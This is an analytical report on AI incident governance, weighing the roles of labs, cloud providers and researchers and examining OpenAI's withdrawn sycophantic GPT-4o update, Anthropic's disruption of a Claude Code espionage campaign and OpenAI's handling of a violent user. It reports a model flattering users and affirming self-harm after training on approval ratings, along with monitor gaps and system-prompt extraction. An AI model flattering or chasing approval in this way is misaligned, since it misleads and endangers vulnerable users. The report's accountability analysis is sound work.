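# Frontier labs, cloud providers and researchers in AI governance and incident response: the case for involving them and the limits of relying on them

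## What labs, cloud providers and researchers can see and do, and the argument for involving them

AI governance consists of the laws, standards, company policies and institutions meant to steer how organisations build and use artificial intelligence. Part of it deals with incidents, in which an AI system causes harm or acts outside its permitted limits, and near misses, which could have caused serious harm but did not. Incident response means detecting, containing and investigating incidents and repairing their effects. Private organisations do most of this work today because they own the systems and keep the records. Governments therefore have to decide how closely to oversee these organisations and how far to trust what they report about themselves.

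Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Cloud providers, such as Microsoft and Amazon, rent out the computers on which others train or run AI models, and some also sell access to other companies' models. Outside researchers study a lab's systems without being its employees, either at the lab's invitation or from public evidence. The groups overlap a good deal. Google is both a lab and a cloud provider, and a cloud provider that hosts a lab is often also its business partner. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) points to OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft and Anthropic's with Amazon and Google.

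### What each group can see

Labs have the most information about their models, and they have it first. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a government-backed review of the research, developers know which data went into training, what safety problems came up during development, and how the model performed in internal tests, while outsiders mostly do not. Leading companies also use models internally that are more capable than any they offer the public. Outsiders cannot make up for this lack of access by building a copy, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and that cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020.

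Once a model is on the market, the lab also holds the conversations people have with it. For agents, meaning models that take actions with software tools over many steps with little human input, it may also hold a log of those actions. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes how companies sift this material by machine, since staff could not read it all. Fast classifiers, which sort text into acceptable and suspect, screen inputs and outputs in real time. Slower, more expensive classifiers recheck whatever the fast ones flag, and periodic reviews of the pooled logs look for failures that real-time screening cannot catch. Monitors still miss a lot. In one analysis of incidents in generative AI cloud services, cited in the paper, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3 percent of the cases. Harm spread thinly over many users may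 reach the lab only as a complaint, a police matter or a news story.

Heim and colleagues drew on conversations and the privacy policies of large and small cloud providers to establish what these companies already collect. Providers have customers' names, billing addresses, payment details and IP addresses, though Heim and colleagues warn that customers can fake much of this identifying information. Providers also know what hardware a customer has rented and for how many hours, how much power it draws, and how much traffic passes between the machines. From this they can probably work out whether a large customer is training a model or running a finished one, and how much computing the job has used. They normally can't inspect the customer's code or data, because they design their services to prevent it. A company that sells ready-made models as a service is in a position closer to a lab's.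 Amazon and Microsoft, for instance, both describe filters that screen what users put into their AI systems and what comes out.

Outside researchers see what any user sees, plus whatever access somebody grants them. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) examines lawsuits over AI and other automated systems and identifies seven things that companies tend to have and their challengers tend to lack: the model, the data, internal documentation, logs of how people use the system, expertise, computing power, and testing infrastructure. Debates about access usually focus on the model and the data, but a researcher with access to a model gains little without the computing power to test it systematically. The paper concludes that one kind of access can often substitute for another. For example, good documentation and enough computing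 power may partly make up for limited access to the model.

According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), third-party assessors may be free of conflicts of interest but often lack the access they need to assess risk. The paper also says that non-public information is likely to become more important, partly because developers may publish less about their systems to avoid helping criminals and hostile states get past the safeguards.

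### What each group can do in an emergency

The lab usually has the quickest remedy. It can withdraw a model, return to an earlier version, restrict what the model can do, or cut off a user. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) classifies how organisations responded to real incidents, and its categories include restricting a system or feature, limiting access, and investigating. In one case, Microsoft revoked an access token, a kind of digital key, after its own AI researchers accidentally exposed internal data. Any organisation that issues passwords or keys can do the same when they leak. But a lab cannot withdraw a model once it has published the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone with a copy can keep running it.

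A cloud provider can suspend a customer's account and cut off its access to computing hardware. Heim and colleagues rate this as highly feasible and already in wide use. Providers currently cannot pick out one dangerous model among everything a customer runs without looking at the customer's code or data. They can stop a single job if someone identifies it for them, but otherwise they may have to shut down everything the customer runs. Suspension matters most when the lab's own controls have failed. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) recommends it for loss of control, where a model is spreading by itself and needs more hardware to continue.

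Researchers can warn the lab, a government, other users or the public, but they cannot switch anything off. A company dealing with an incident might also call in experts it has vetted beforehand to help patch a model.

Each of these powers is limited on its own. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) traces a chain of control that runs across borders from the model to the computers, the application and the place of use, and no organisation holds all of it. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that the same is true in emergencies, when labs, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and governments may all have to act but none has authority over the rest. If they don't plan together beforehand, they will have to start the necessary discussions during the crisis. Mengesha proposes a public registry where each of them files in advance what it would do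 in a given scenario, and a public authority checks the plans for gaps and overlaps.

### Sharing, reporting and responding

People in the field often use "information sharing", "incident reporting" and "incident response" interchangeably. The clearest attempt to separate them is a May 2026 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, defines the terms as follows.

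- Information sharing is the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. It runs in several directions, needs no triggering event and depends on trust.
- Incident reporting is a formal notice to a designated public authority that a qualifying event has occurred. It runs one way, and usually a law or an agreement compels it.
- Incident response is the coordinated work of containing an incident, limiting the damage and recovering. It happens in real time, and the affected developer's technical, legal and security teams lead it, with outside specialists or government agencies joining in serious cases.

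Suppose a lab discovers a prompt that bypasses its model's safeguards. Telling other labs about it is information sharing. If someone has already used the prompt to do harm serious enough to meet a legal threshold, notifying the authority is incident reporting. Blocking the prompt and closing the accounts that exploited it is incident response. The Forum rightly insists that a duty to report does not create the ability to respond, since an authority can receive a good report and have nobody able to act on it.

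The brief's recommendations need more caution than its definitions, because each would reduce what the Forum's members must disclose. The Forum wants narrow, precise definitions of a reportable incident, drafted with input from the companies that will have to report, and deadlines that leave time for thorough analysis. It also considers voluntary channels generally better suited to near misses than formal reporting. There are decent reasons for all of this, since too many trivial reports can obscure the serious ones and a hasty report may be wrong.

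Sidhu and colleagues observe that mature high-risk industries build near-miss tracking into their detection systems, and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. The Frontier Model Forum runs a voluntary channel, based on a March 2025 agreement, for sharing information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Recipients may use the information only for safety and security. So far the sharing has taken place among the Forum's six member companies. The Forum reports that it has led to concrete improvements, but doesn't describe any, and plans to bring in other developers and explore sharing with governments. In slides for a May 2026 workshop, the Forum stated that it has no part in mandatory incident reporting. A near miss that a member handled as the brief recommends could therefore, for now, stay among the six companies.

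### The argument for involving them

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) was an early and influential statement of the case. It was written by 24 people from universities, policy institutes and companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper argues that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly in the most capable models, that misuse of a released model is hard to prevent, and that the abilities spread quickly once they exist. If nobody can predict what a model will be able to do, regulators cannot write the rules once and leave them unchanged. They need a continuing view of development, which the paper calls visibility and proposes to achieve through voluntary disclosure, compulsory disclosure, audits and protection for whistleblowers.

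*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a scheme for who should report what to whom. Only governments would receive details of training runs and methods, which are commercially sensitive. Governments, other developers and independent experts would all receive test results, accounts of incidents and near misses, evidence of dangerous abilities, and descriptions of safeguards. A developer would receive information only if it also contributed some. The paper also cites the European Union's AI Act as an example of what happens when officials lack insight into the technology. Early drafts of the Act did not address foundation models, the general-purpose models behind today's chatbots.

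The argument has four premises, and work from 2026 supports each of them, though not equally well.

It is hard to deny that these organisations can see failures that happen before release or inside the company. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that regulators have no independent way to find out which internal systems exist, what they can do or how staff use them. *The Closing Window* (2026) goes further, arguing that a developer could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model without officials knowing that it existed. These organisations seem less able to see failures after release, given the share of incidents that people had to report by hand.

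Labs, cloud providers and researchers are better able than governments to understand what they see. Hadfield and Freedman's *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* describes government's "technical deficit", its limited access to the proprietary knowledge it would need to turn a demand such as "make AI safe" into workable requirements. But according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, even a lab's own researchers often cannot trace how a given input leads to a given output.

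People inside frontier labs know about deployment pressure, the commercial and competitive reasons to release a model, or keep it running, before doubts about it are settled. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less careful rival. Outsiders can guess at this pressure in general, but only insiders know that a particular test was cut short in a particular week. Kolt and colleagues therefore want companies to report when their internal safety procedures failed or when they did not adopt them. This inside knowledge is the strongest reason to include employees as well as official spokespeople.

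Labs and cloud providers can also act fastest. A regulator that learned of a dangerous model would still have to ask the lab or the cloud provider to stop it. Major legislation takes years, while the best systems improve from month to month.

If the four premises hold, governance that left these organisations out would often miss what was happening and would otherwise be slow to act, so they have to be involved somehow. Their involvement could range from a legal duty to hand over logs and obey a shutdown order to helping officials draft the rules. The premises support the legal duty very well but the drafting role much less, since an organisation can have indispensable information without being suited to write the rules.

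Companies in other industries already have the more modest kind of involvement. Airlines check passengers' identities and refuse boarding under rules that governments set, and banks keep records and act against illicit transfers. Drawing on these precedents, Heim and colleagues propose that cloud providers serve as securers, record keepers, verifiers and enforcers for AI rules.

### What relying on them would require

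Accountability means having to explain one's conduct to someone who can check the explanation and impose consequences. Relying on labs, cloud providers and researchers for accountability, rather than just involving them, also means assuming that they look, that they report what they find, and that others can check their reports.

Being able to see a failure does not mean looking for it. Mengesha argues that companies have a standing reason to spend too little on preparing for failure, because they bear the cost while the benefit spreads across society. What they publicly commit to is at least on record. Sidhu and colleagues went through the published safety and security frameworks of eleven developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI) to see which practices for monitoring a model after release they describe. Counting up their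 entries gives this picture:

| Practice | Explicit | Vague or ambiguous | No mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channels for reporting problems | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| Rewards for finding flaws (bug bounties) | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Monitoring of users | 7 | 0 | 4 |
| Monitoring of outputs | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Internal escalation and whistleblowing | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Incident response | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Adversarial testing (red-teaming) | 5 | 6 | 0 |
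| Tracing of outputs downstream | 2 | 0 | 9 |

Amazon describes security centres that operate around the clock and set procedures for escalating incidents. OpenAI and Cohere refer to incident response plans without operational detail. Meta's framework covers risk assessment before release but very little of what happens afterwards. Sidhu and colleagues stress that these public documents do not capture everything a company does internally, so a gap is weak evidence that nobody is monitoring. The gaps still matter for accountability, because it is hard to hold a company to a practice it has never described.

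Developers are less dependable at reporting problems than at looking for them. Kolt and colleagues write that a developer might keep quiet to protect trade secrets or its reputation, to avoid legal liability, or because it fears that competitors will not disclose their own problems. They add that if the law requires companies to disclose the results of safety tests, some may test less rigorously. They propose legal protection for companies that report in good faith and penalties for those that misreport. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* describes another problem, which regulators face. Whether a law applies to a developer may depend on how much computing it used or what its system can do, but regulators cannot demand that information until they have shown that the law applies.

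Researchers can also check companies' claims about their systems, but they usually face what Cen and colleagues call the "privatization of proof": the company that holds the evidence can demand a justification for access, and nobody can supply one without first having the evidence. Their best example is software that American prosecutors use to interpret DNA samples. Defendants sought the source code of one such program, TrueAllele, in 24 proceedings, and courts refused to order disclosure in 21. One court that refused cited published descriptions of the method and validation studies, most of which the program's own developer had written. But even an honest description of a system may leave out something important. When a court ordered the release of the code of a similar program, FST, an audit found a design choice that the documentation had not revealed and that overstated the likelihood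 of guilt.

Many frontier labs have published frameworks that commit them to particular safeguards as their models grow more capable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found few outside assessments of whether companies comply with these frameworks, no standardised audits, and an uneven record of keeping earlier voluntary promises.

### Objections, and whether governments could do it themselves

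The obvious objection to involving labs is conflict of interest. When AI companies govern themselves, as Hadfield and Freedman put it, the regulator and the regulated party are the same, and the appearance of self-restraint can reduce political support for binding rules. The literature arguing for involvement has a similar conflict. Lab employees helped write Anderljung and colleagues' paper, and Kolt did the work on responsible reporting at Google DeepMind. That is a reason to read them carefully, though not to dismiss them. Anderljung and colleagues concluded that self-regulation would probably not be enough and that governments would have to step in, which a company trying to avoid regulation would not choose to publish. They also conceded that regulation can strengthen the dominant firms.

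Researchers and auditors who check the labs' work also have conflicts of interest. A researcher who needs a lab's permission to study its models has a reason to stay on good terms with it, and an auditor needs clients. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts what would do most for AI security, and sharing information about threats and incidents came second in importance. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a firm that sells testing and auditing to frontier labs, and the paper discloses that Irregular could profit if its recommendations were adopted. The disclosure is exemplary, and independent reviewers examined the work with that conflict in mind. Still, the conflict suggests how hard it is to find people who know these systems well and have no commercial tie to them.

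Another objection would hold even if every lab were honest. How much risk to accept in return for faster progress is a choice about values, and nobody elected the labs to make it. Hadfield and Freedman call this the "democratic deficit". Even if a company knows better than anyone how its model fails, that doesn't give it the authority to decide how many failures the public should tolerate.

The usual reply is that governments can build their own expertise. Anderljung and colleagues urged them to do so, warning that a regulator without it risks regulatory capture, in which the industry steers the rules towards its own interests. Kolt and colleagues point to the United Kingdom's AI Safety Institute, a government body set up to evaluate advanced models. In the United States, building this expertise is difficult in practice. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites a severe shortage of federal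 staff with AI expertise, which uncompetitive pay makes hard to fix, and notes that the expertise firms offer to regulators is mixed with self-interest.

Expert staff would help an agency read logs and recognise poor explanations, but it would also need the legal right to demand records and give orders, such as to shut down a system. Even with both, the agency would depend on the labs to describe what happened and carry out a shutdown, but it would no longer have to accept their assessments of themselves. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends a similar approach under the motto "trust but verify", which involves drawing on the industry's expertise, verifying its safety claims independently, and protecting whistleblowers and outside evaluators.

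Hadfield and Freedman would have private organisations do the verification under government licence. The government would decide which outcomes matter, competing verifiers would design and run the tests, and a verifier whose independence or methods failed would lose its licence. Freedman runs Fathom, the organisation that published the essay and promotes the scheme. The scheme would take testing out of the labs' hands, but verifiers would compete for business from the companies they examine, and a lenient one might attract more clients. The government would need to be able to tell a lenient test from a rigorous one before revoking a licence, so the scheme also requires expertise within government.

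## The ChatGPT update OpenAI withdrew in April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a fault known as sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, which cites Bloomberg, one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT supplied them.

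OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, is short and attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May and gives outsiders the company's version of how it decided to release the update.

### How the update passed its tests

OpenAI shapes a model's behaviour partly by having it write responses, scoring them with several "reward signals", and adjusting the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings probably added to the problem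 because people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer.

The finished model then went through OpenAI's usual checks:

| Check | What it covered | Result for this update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations (tests on prepared questions) | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | No failure mentioned |
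| Spot checks by expert staff ("vibe checks") | How the model feels in use | Some testers felt it was slightly off |
| A/B test (a trial comparing versions on a small number of users) | Ratings, preferences, usage patterns | Users seemed to like it |
| Sycophancy evaluation | – | Did not exist |

The missing test is hard to explain by ignorance of the risk. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while. Researchers at the company were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but OpenAI had not made that work part of its release process. The tests that could block a launch mainly covered deliberate misuse, so a model that harmed a well-meaning user by agreeing with them could pass.

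The metrics were good, but a few testers were uneasy about the model. OpenAI released the update because of "the positive signals from the users who tried out the model", and afterwards called this the wrong decision. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thought the biggest mistake was trusting the metrics over the testers' impressions.

The A/B test results were also weaker evidence than they looked, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' ratings, and ratings were among the things the test measured. A model trained to win approval should do well on such a test even if its advice is bad, so the test was a poor check for sycophancy. The testers' impressions were the only evidence that didn't depend on pleasing users or on a prepared set of questions.

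The warning sounds stronger in a New York Times investigation from late 2025, which drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, according to ProPakistani's *OpenAI Knew ChatGPT Was Dangerously Sycophantic* (2025). In the Khaleej Times reprint, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, four employees describe a version called HH that won the A/B test. Users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. But the Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, according to a summary in The Decoder.

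This doesn't fit well with OpenAI's account, in which hands-on testers never explicitly flagged sycophancy and some worried more about tone and style. People may have remembered the warning as clearer than it was, or OpenAI may have played it down in its post. OpenAI has the testers' notes from that week, which would probably settle the matter.

The episode is also a fairly concrete example of deployment pressure, which came through usage metrics. The Decoder reports that daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of ChatGPT's success, and HH raised them. Neither of OpenAI's accounts mentions a deadline or a rival's launch. A feeling that something is "slightly off" is weak grounds for stopping a release, and a company that stopped for every such feeling might never release anything. But waiting would have done little harm here, because the previous GPT-4o worked well enough for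 OpenAI to go back to it a few days later.

### What users could see, and what only OpenAI could undo

Before the release, nobody outside OpenAI could have known that the test results conflicted with the testers' judgment. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance, and later admitted that its release notes gave too little information about the changes. Users noticed the flattery quickly after the release. Before OpenAI withdrew the update, its chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded in a post that recent versions had become "too sycophant-y and annoying" (quoted in Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users*).

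Outsiders could also compare the behaviour with OpenAI's published rules, the Model Spec. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) the day before the rollback that the model plainly broke them. It was harder for outsiders to find the cause. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted ChatGPT's system prompt, the hidden instructions given to it before each conversation, and compared it with the prompt in use after the rollback to find wording that might explain the flattery. OpenAI attributed the flattery to the model's training, which a system prompt would not reveal.

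Users could complain, add their own instructions or stop using ChatGPT, but the model ran on computers that OpenAI controlled. A cloud provider might have been able to cut off the service, but not to restore the older version. OpenAI watched the early signs for two days, changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to reduce the damage, and began a full rollback on Monday that took about 24 hours. That is fast for a product with 500 million weekly users, and it supports the case for involving the lab in incident response. However, OpenAI's own staff had partly sensed the problem before the launch.

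### A number that only a developer can produce

Six months later OpenAI published a different kind of inside knowledge. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that around 0.15 percent of ChatGPT users in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. Dataconomy (2025) gives the number of weekly users at the time as more than 800 million, which makes that about 1.2 million people. OpenAI also estimates that 0.07 percent, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, though the two groups overlap.

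No hospital or health ministry could have produced these estimates, because OpenAI holds the conversations, and no one else can check them. OpenAI decided what counted as an explicit indicator, built the detector and ran it, and it warns that the estimates may change materially as its methods improve. Its main worry is false alarms. As in screening for rare diseases, even a low false-alarm rate produces many of them when very few people have the condition. If the detector wrongly flagged one user in every thousand, it would flag about 800,000 people by mistake, two-thirds of the reported total. Missed cases would have the opposite effect, making the reported total too low. OpenAI acknowledges the trade-off, but its post gives no error rates, so readers cannot judge the size of either effect.

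In the same post, OpenAI estimates that newer safeguards and an improved model cut the rate of replies falling short of its standards in conversations about suicide and self-harm by 65 percent. This figure also depends on OpenAI's definitions. More than 170 outside clinicians contributed, some of them by rating replies, and the raters agreed with each other 71 to 77 percent of the time. Their involvement adds some credibility, but clinicians who rate the replies OpenAI selects cannot tell whether the selection was fair.

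These figures don't show whether ChatGPT helps or harms distressed people. Finding out would require following people over time, which OpenAI has done on a small scale. According to the Times investigation, OpenAI and a team at MIT analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 users and ran a monthlong study of 981 people. This was OpenAI's first research into its users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The study found that people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier, but that may be because lonely people use it more.

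### What the lawsuits have made public

Users keep copies of their own conversations, and some users or their families have used them in lawsuits. In August 2025 the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long exchanges with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. Their complaint quotes messages in which they allege the chatbot helped him plan his death. Allan Brooks, who is also suing, spent weeks convinced, with ChatGPT's encouragement, that he had made a great mathematical discovery. According to the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026), Adler reviewed Brooks's logs and found that ChatGPT had agreed with Brooks in 86 percent of their communications and flattered him in 91 percent.

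These logs show what the chatbot wrote to someone in trouble, which OpenAI's percentages leave out. They can't show how often such replies occur, because people bring a case when something has gone badly wrong. To connect the two kinds of evidence, somebody independent would have to read a representative sample of ordinary conversations, which raises privacy problems.

The states' complaints add less new evidence than their length suggests. Florida, the first to sue, in June 2026, states that it has personal knowledge only of OpenAI's public statements and pleads everything else "upon information and belief". Much of its complaint comes from news reports, academic studies and the private suits. According to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*, Florida also alleges that OpenAI brought forward GPT-4o's original launch in May 2024 to beat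 Google by a day and cut months of safety testing to one week. If true, this would be a very ordinary case of deployment pressure.

PPC Land points out that Florida also quotes OpenAI's first account of the sycophancy episode against the company. Kolt and colleagues had warned that fear of liability would discourage developers from reporting their own failures. A lawyer advising a lab could cite this example as a reason to publish less the next time an update goes wrong.

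On 14 October 2026 eight more states sued OpenAI: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found large identical passages in the complaints, so they are closer to one set of allegations than eight. The states accuse OpenAI of claiming without foundation that its products were safe, especially for children, and of rushing releases with too little testing. They describe sycophancy as a way of manipulating users and making them dependent, and they cite OpenAI's admissions about agents that broke into another company's systems. Texas also sued on 23 October.

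OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", as quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). It added that no system can be perfect and that it wants policies covering the whole industry. According to OpenAI statistics reported in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026), nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity, and on average they spend under 15 minutes a day on it. These figures may well be right, but they too come from data that only OpenAI holds, and an average is of little use for understanding the few teenagers who spend hours on it.

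The plaintiffs also have interests. All but one of the eight attorneys general are Republicans. Ken Paxton, who sued for Texas, is running for the Senate with money from Elon Musk, whose AI company competes with OpenAI (Klibanoff, 2026, *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*).

A subpoena may eventually reveal more than any of the complaints. In June 2026, a coalition of 42 states demanded records on how OpenAI keeps users engaged, along with details about sycophancy (Harvey, *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*, 2026). OpenAI told Bloomberg Law that it was cooperating (*OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General*, 2026). These records could let investigators compare what the testers wrote in April 2025 with what OpenAI published in May, though more than a year after the event, and the public might still not see the documents.

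### How OpenAI's tests have changed

In its May 2025 account OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good, and to announce updates along with their known limitations. In October 2025 it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard safety tests for future models. According to an addendum to GPT-5's system card, the document in which OpenAI reports a model's safety tests, the company built the new evaluations around cases its models were handling badly. This makes the tests harder to pass and means the scores don't describe everyday use.

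Long conversations needed separate work because, as OpenAI has acknowledged, its safeguards can break down over many messages. The worst cases in the lawsuits developed this way. In 2026 the company described "safety summaries" that help ChatGPT recognise danger building up gradually. For now, they are used only where people may harm themselves or others.

GPT-4o is largely out of use. OpenAI retired several versions of it in February 2026, as the legal newsletter theinnovationattorney reports in *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*. It is less clear how much the 2026 models still flatter people. The lawsuits are a poor guide because every allegation in the October complaints may predate August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).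 The states reply that the current version may be no less dangerous. Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, reported in October that some of the teenage version's protections don't work as intended. Outsiders can run similar checks on any released chatbot, for flattery as well as teen safety, without the company's permission, but they can't find out what its testers thought before the release.

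## Two cases of misuse: an espionage campaign reported, a violent user not reported

Millions of people could see that ChatGPT had become too flattering, but misuse is harder to see from outside because the people responsible hide it. Often only the developer can connect what they typed with the account they used, and the developer then has to decide whether to tell anyone. OpenAI and Anthropic each faced that decision in 2025. In June, OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user who had been writing about gun violence, but it did not tell the police. Eight months later, she killed eight people. In September, Anthropic discovered that spies were using its coding agent, and it told the authorities and eventually the public.

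### What Anthropic found and whom it told

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic's automated monitoring detected suspicious use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a ten-day inquiry found that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using the agent to break into other organisations' networks. The group had roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, but did not publish how many. It notified the authorities and industry partners, and shared information with the affected organisations "where appropriate".

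Anthropic's Logan Graham testified at a House Committee on Homeland Security hearing on 17 December 2025 that the company caught the campaign within two weeks of the first attack it could confirm (*The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). When a congressman asked why it took so long, Graham answered that the group had disguised where its traffic came from and divided the work into pieces that looked harmless individually. Anthropic also gave technical traces of the attack to partners, including other frontier labs with which it has agreements to share information about threats.

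This case shows what a developer can do that others can't. A victim might notice an intruder on its own network, but Anthropic could see that one group was behind some 30 attempts and could cut off the group's access to Claude. However, Anthropic sees only the attackers who choose Claude. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a Chinese state group had used it, and said that in the group's position she would have built something in-house (CyberScoop, *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*).

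### The evidence Anthropic kept private

Anthropic disclosed the campaign publicly on 13 November, about two months after detecting it. In its announcement, it said the attack had peaked at thousands of requests per second. The next day it corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second. Outsiders had no logs from which to work out the right figure.

Security researchers complained that Anthropic's report left out technical details. Reports on hacking campaigns usually list "indicators of compromise", traces such as internet addresses and file signatures that let other organisations check whether the same intruder has broken into their systems. Anthropic published none. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that, as actionable intelligence, "there's nothing in the report". Jen Easterly, a former director of the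 US government's cybersecurity agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks, but pointed out that defenders still didn't know which tasks AI had sped up or how often humans had to step in. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) quotes one critic who called the report "marketing guff", and adds that Anthropic did not answer the outlet's requests for technical information.

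Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied through CyberScoop that the company had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others that have agreements with it, and had not wanted to make them public. That answers half of the complaint, since private sharing can protect the organisations that receive the indicators, and publishing them might show the attackers how they were detected. But a small company outside those agreements gets no help, and the public still cannot check Anthropic's most striking claim, that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. Klein himself qualified that claim by noting that people built the system that directed Claude, which he called the hardest part, and that people chose the targets and reviewed the results.

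Parts of the US government also seem to have been poorly informed. On 2 December two senators, Hassan and Ernst (2025), wrote to the National Cyber Director to ask when Anthropic had notified his office or the agencies it works with, and which of them were involved in the response. At the hearing two weeks later, a congressman asked Graham what the Department of Homeland Security could see of such incidents, and he said he wasn't familiar with that. Graham runs a research team and may not deal with the department, so his answer is weak evidence that the warning didn't reach the right officials, but better evidence that labs reported to the government informally. He asked Congress for stronger channels. At the time, even the law that protects companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats was due to expire within weeks.

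Going public was also fairly easy for Anthropic. The culprits were foreign spies, and the company had caught them. Its report recommends that security teams use AI for defence, which Anthropic sells, and Graham used the case to argue for a policy Anthropic supports, limiting exports of advanced chips to China. These circumstances don't make the account false, but they make the episode a poor guide to what a lab will disclose when disclosure would make it look bad.

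Anthropic's reports have since become easier to check. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 and includes indicators of compromise for several of them. For a Russian espionage group, it points to a separate Microsoft report on the same method of attack, so readers can compare the two. Still, Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable it found, not typical ones, so readers can't use them to estimate how common misuse is or how much of it goes undetected. Some misuse clearly goes undetected for a while. One activist hacker worked for a month using access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, which makes an intruder's traffic look like the customer's own.

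In the same report, Anthropic accuses seven Chinese AI labs of secretly using Claude's answers to train their own models. Anthropic is the investigator, the injured party and a competitor of the accused, and most of the evidence is in its own logs. Anthropic may well be right, but in a court or a trade dispute somebody else would have to see those logs.

### What OpenAI saw before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

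On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself (Chiang, 2026, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*).

OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account the previous June. The public learned of the ban about ten days after the shooting, when the Wall Street Journal reported it. According to the summary in Israel National News, she had described scenarios of gun violence over several days, which set off automated alerts. Employees argued about whether the posts pointed to a real threat, and some wanted to tell the Canadian police, but the company's leaders decided against it. Roughly a dozen employees reviewed the account, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests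 OpenAI Made a Choice*, by Edelson, a law firm that is pressing OpenAI to disclose more.

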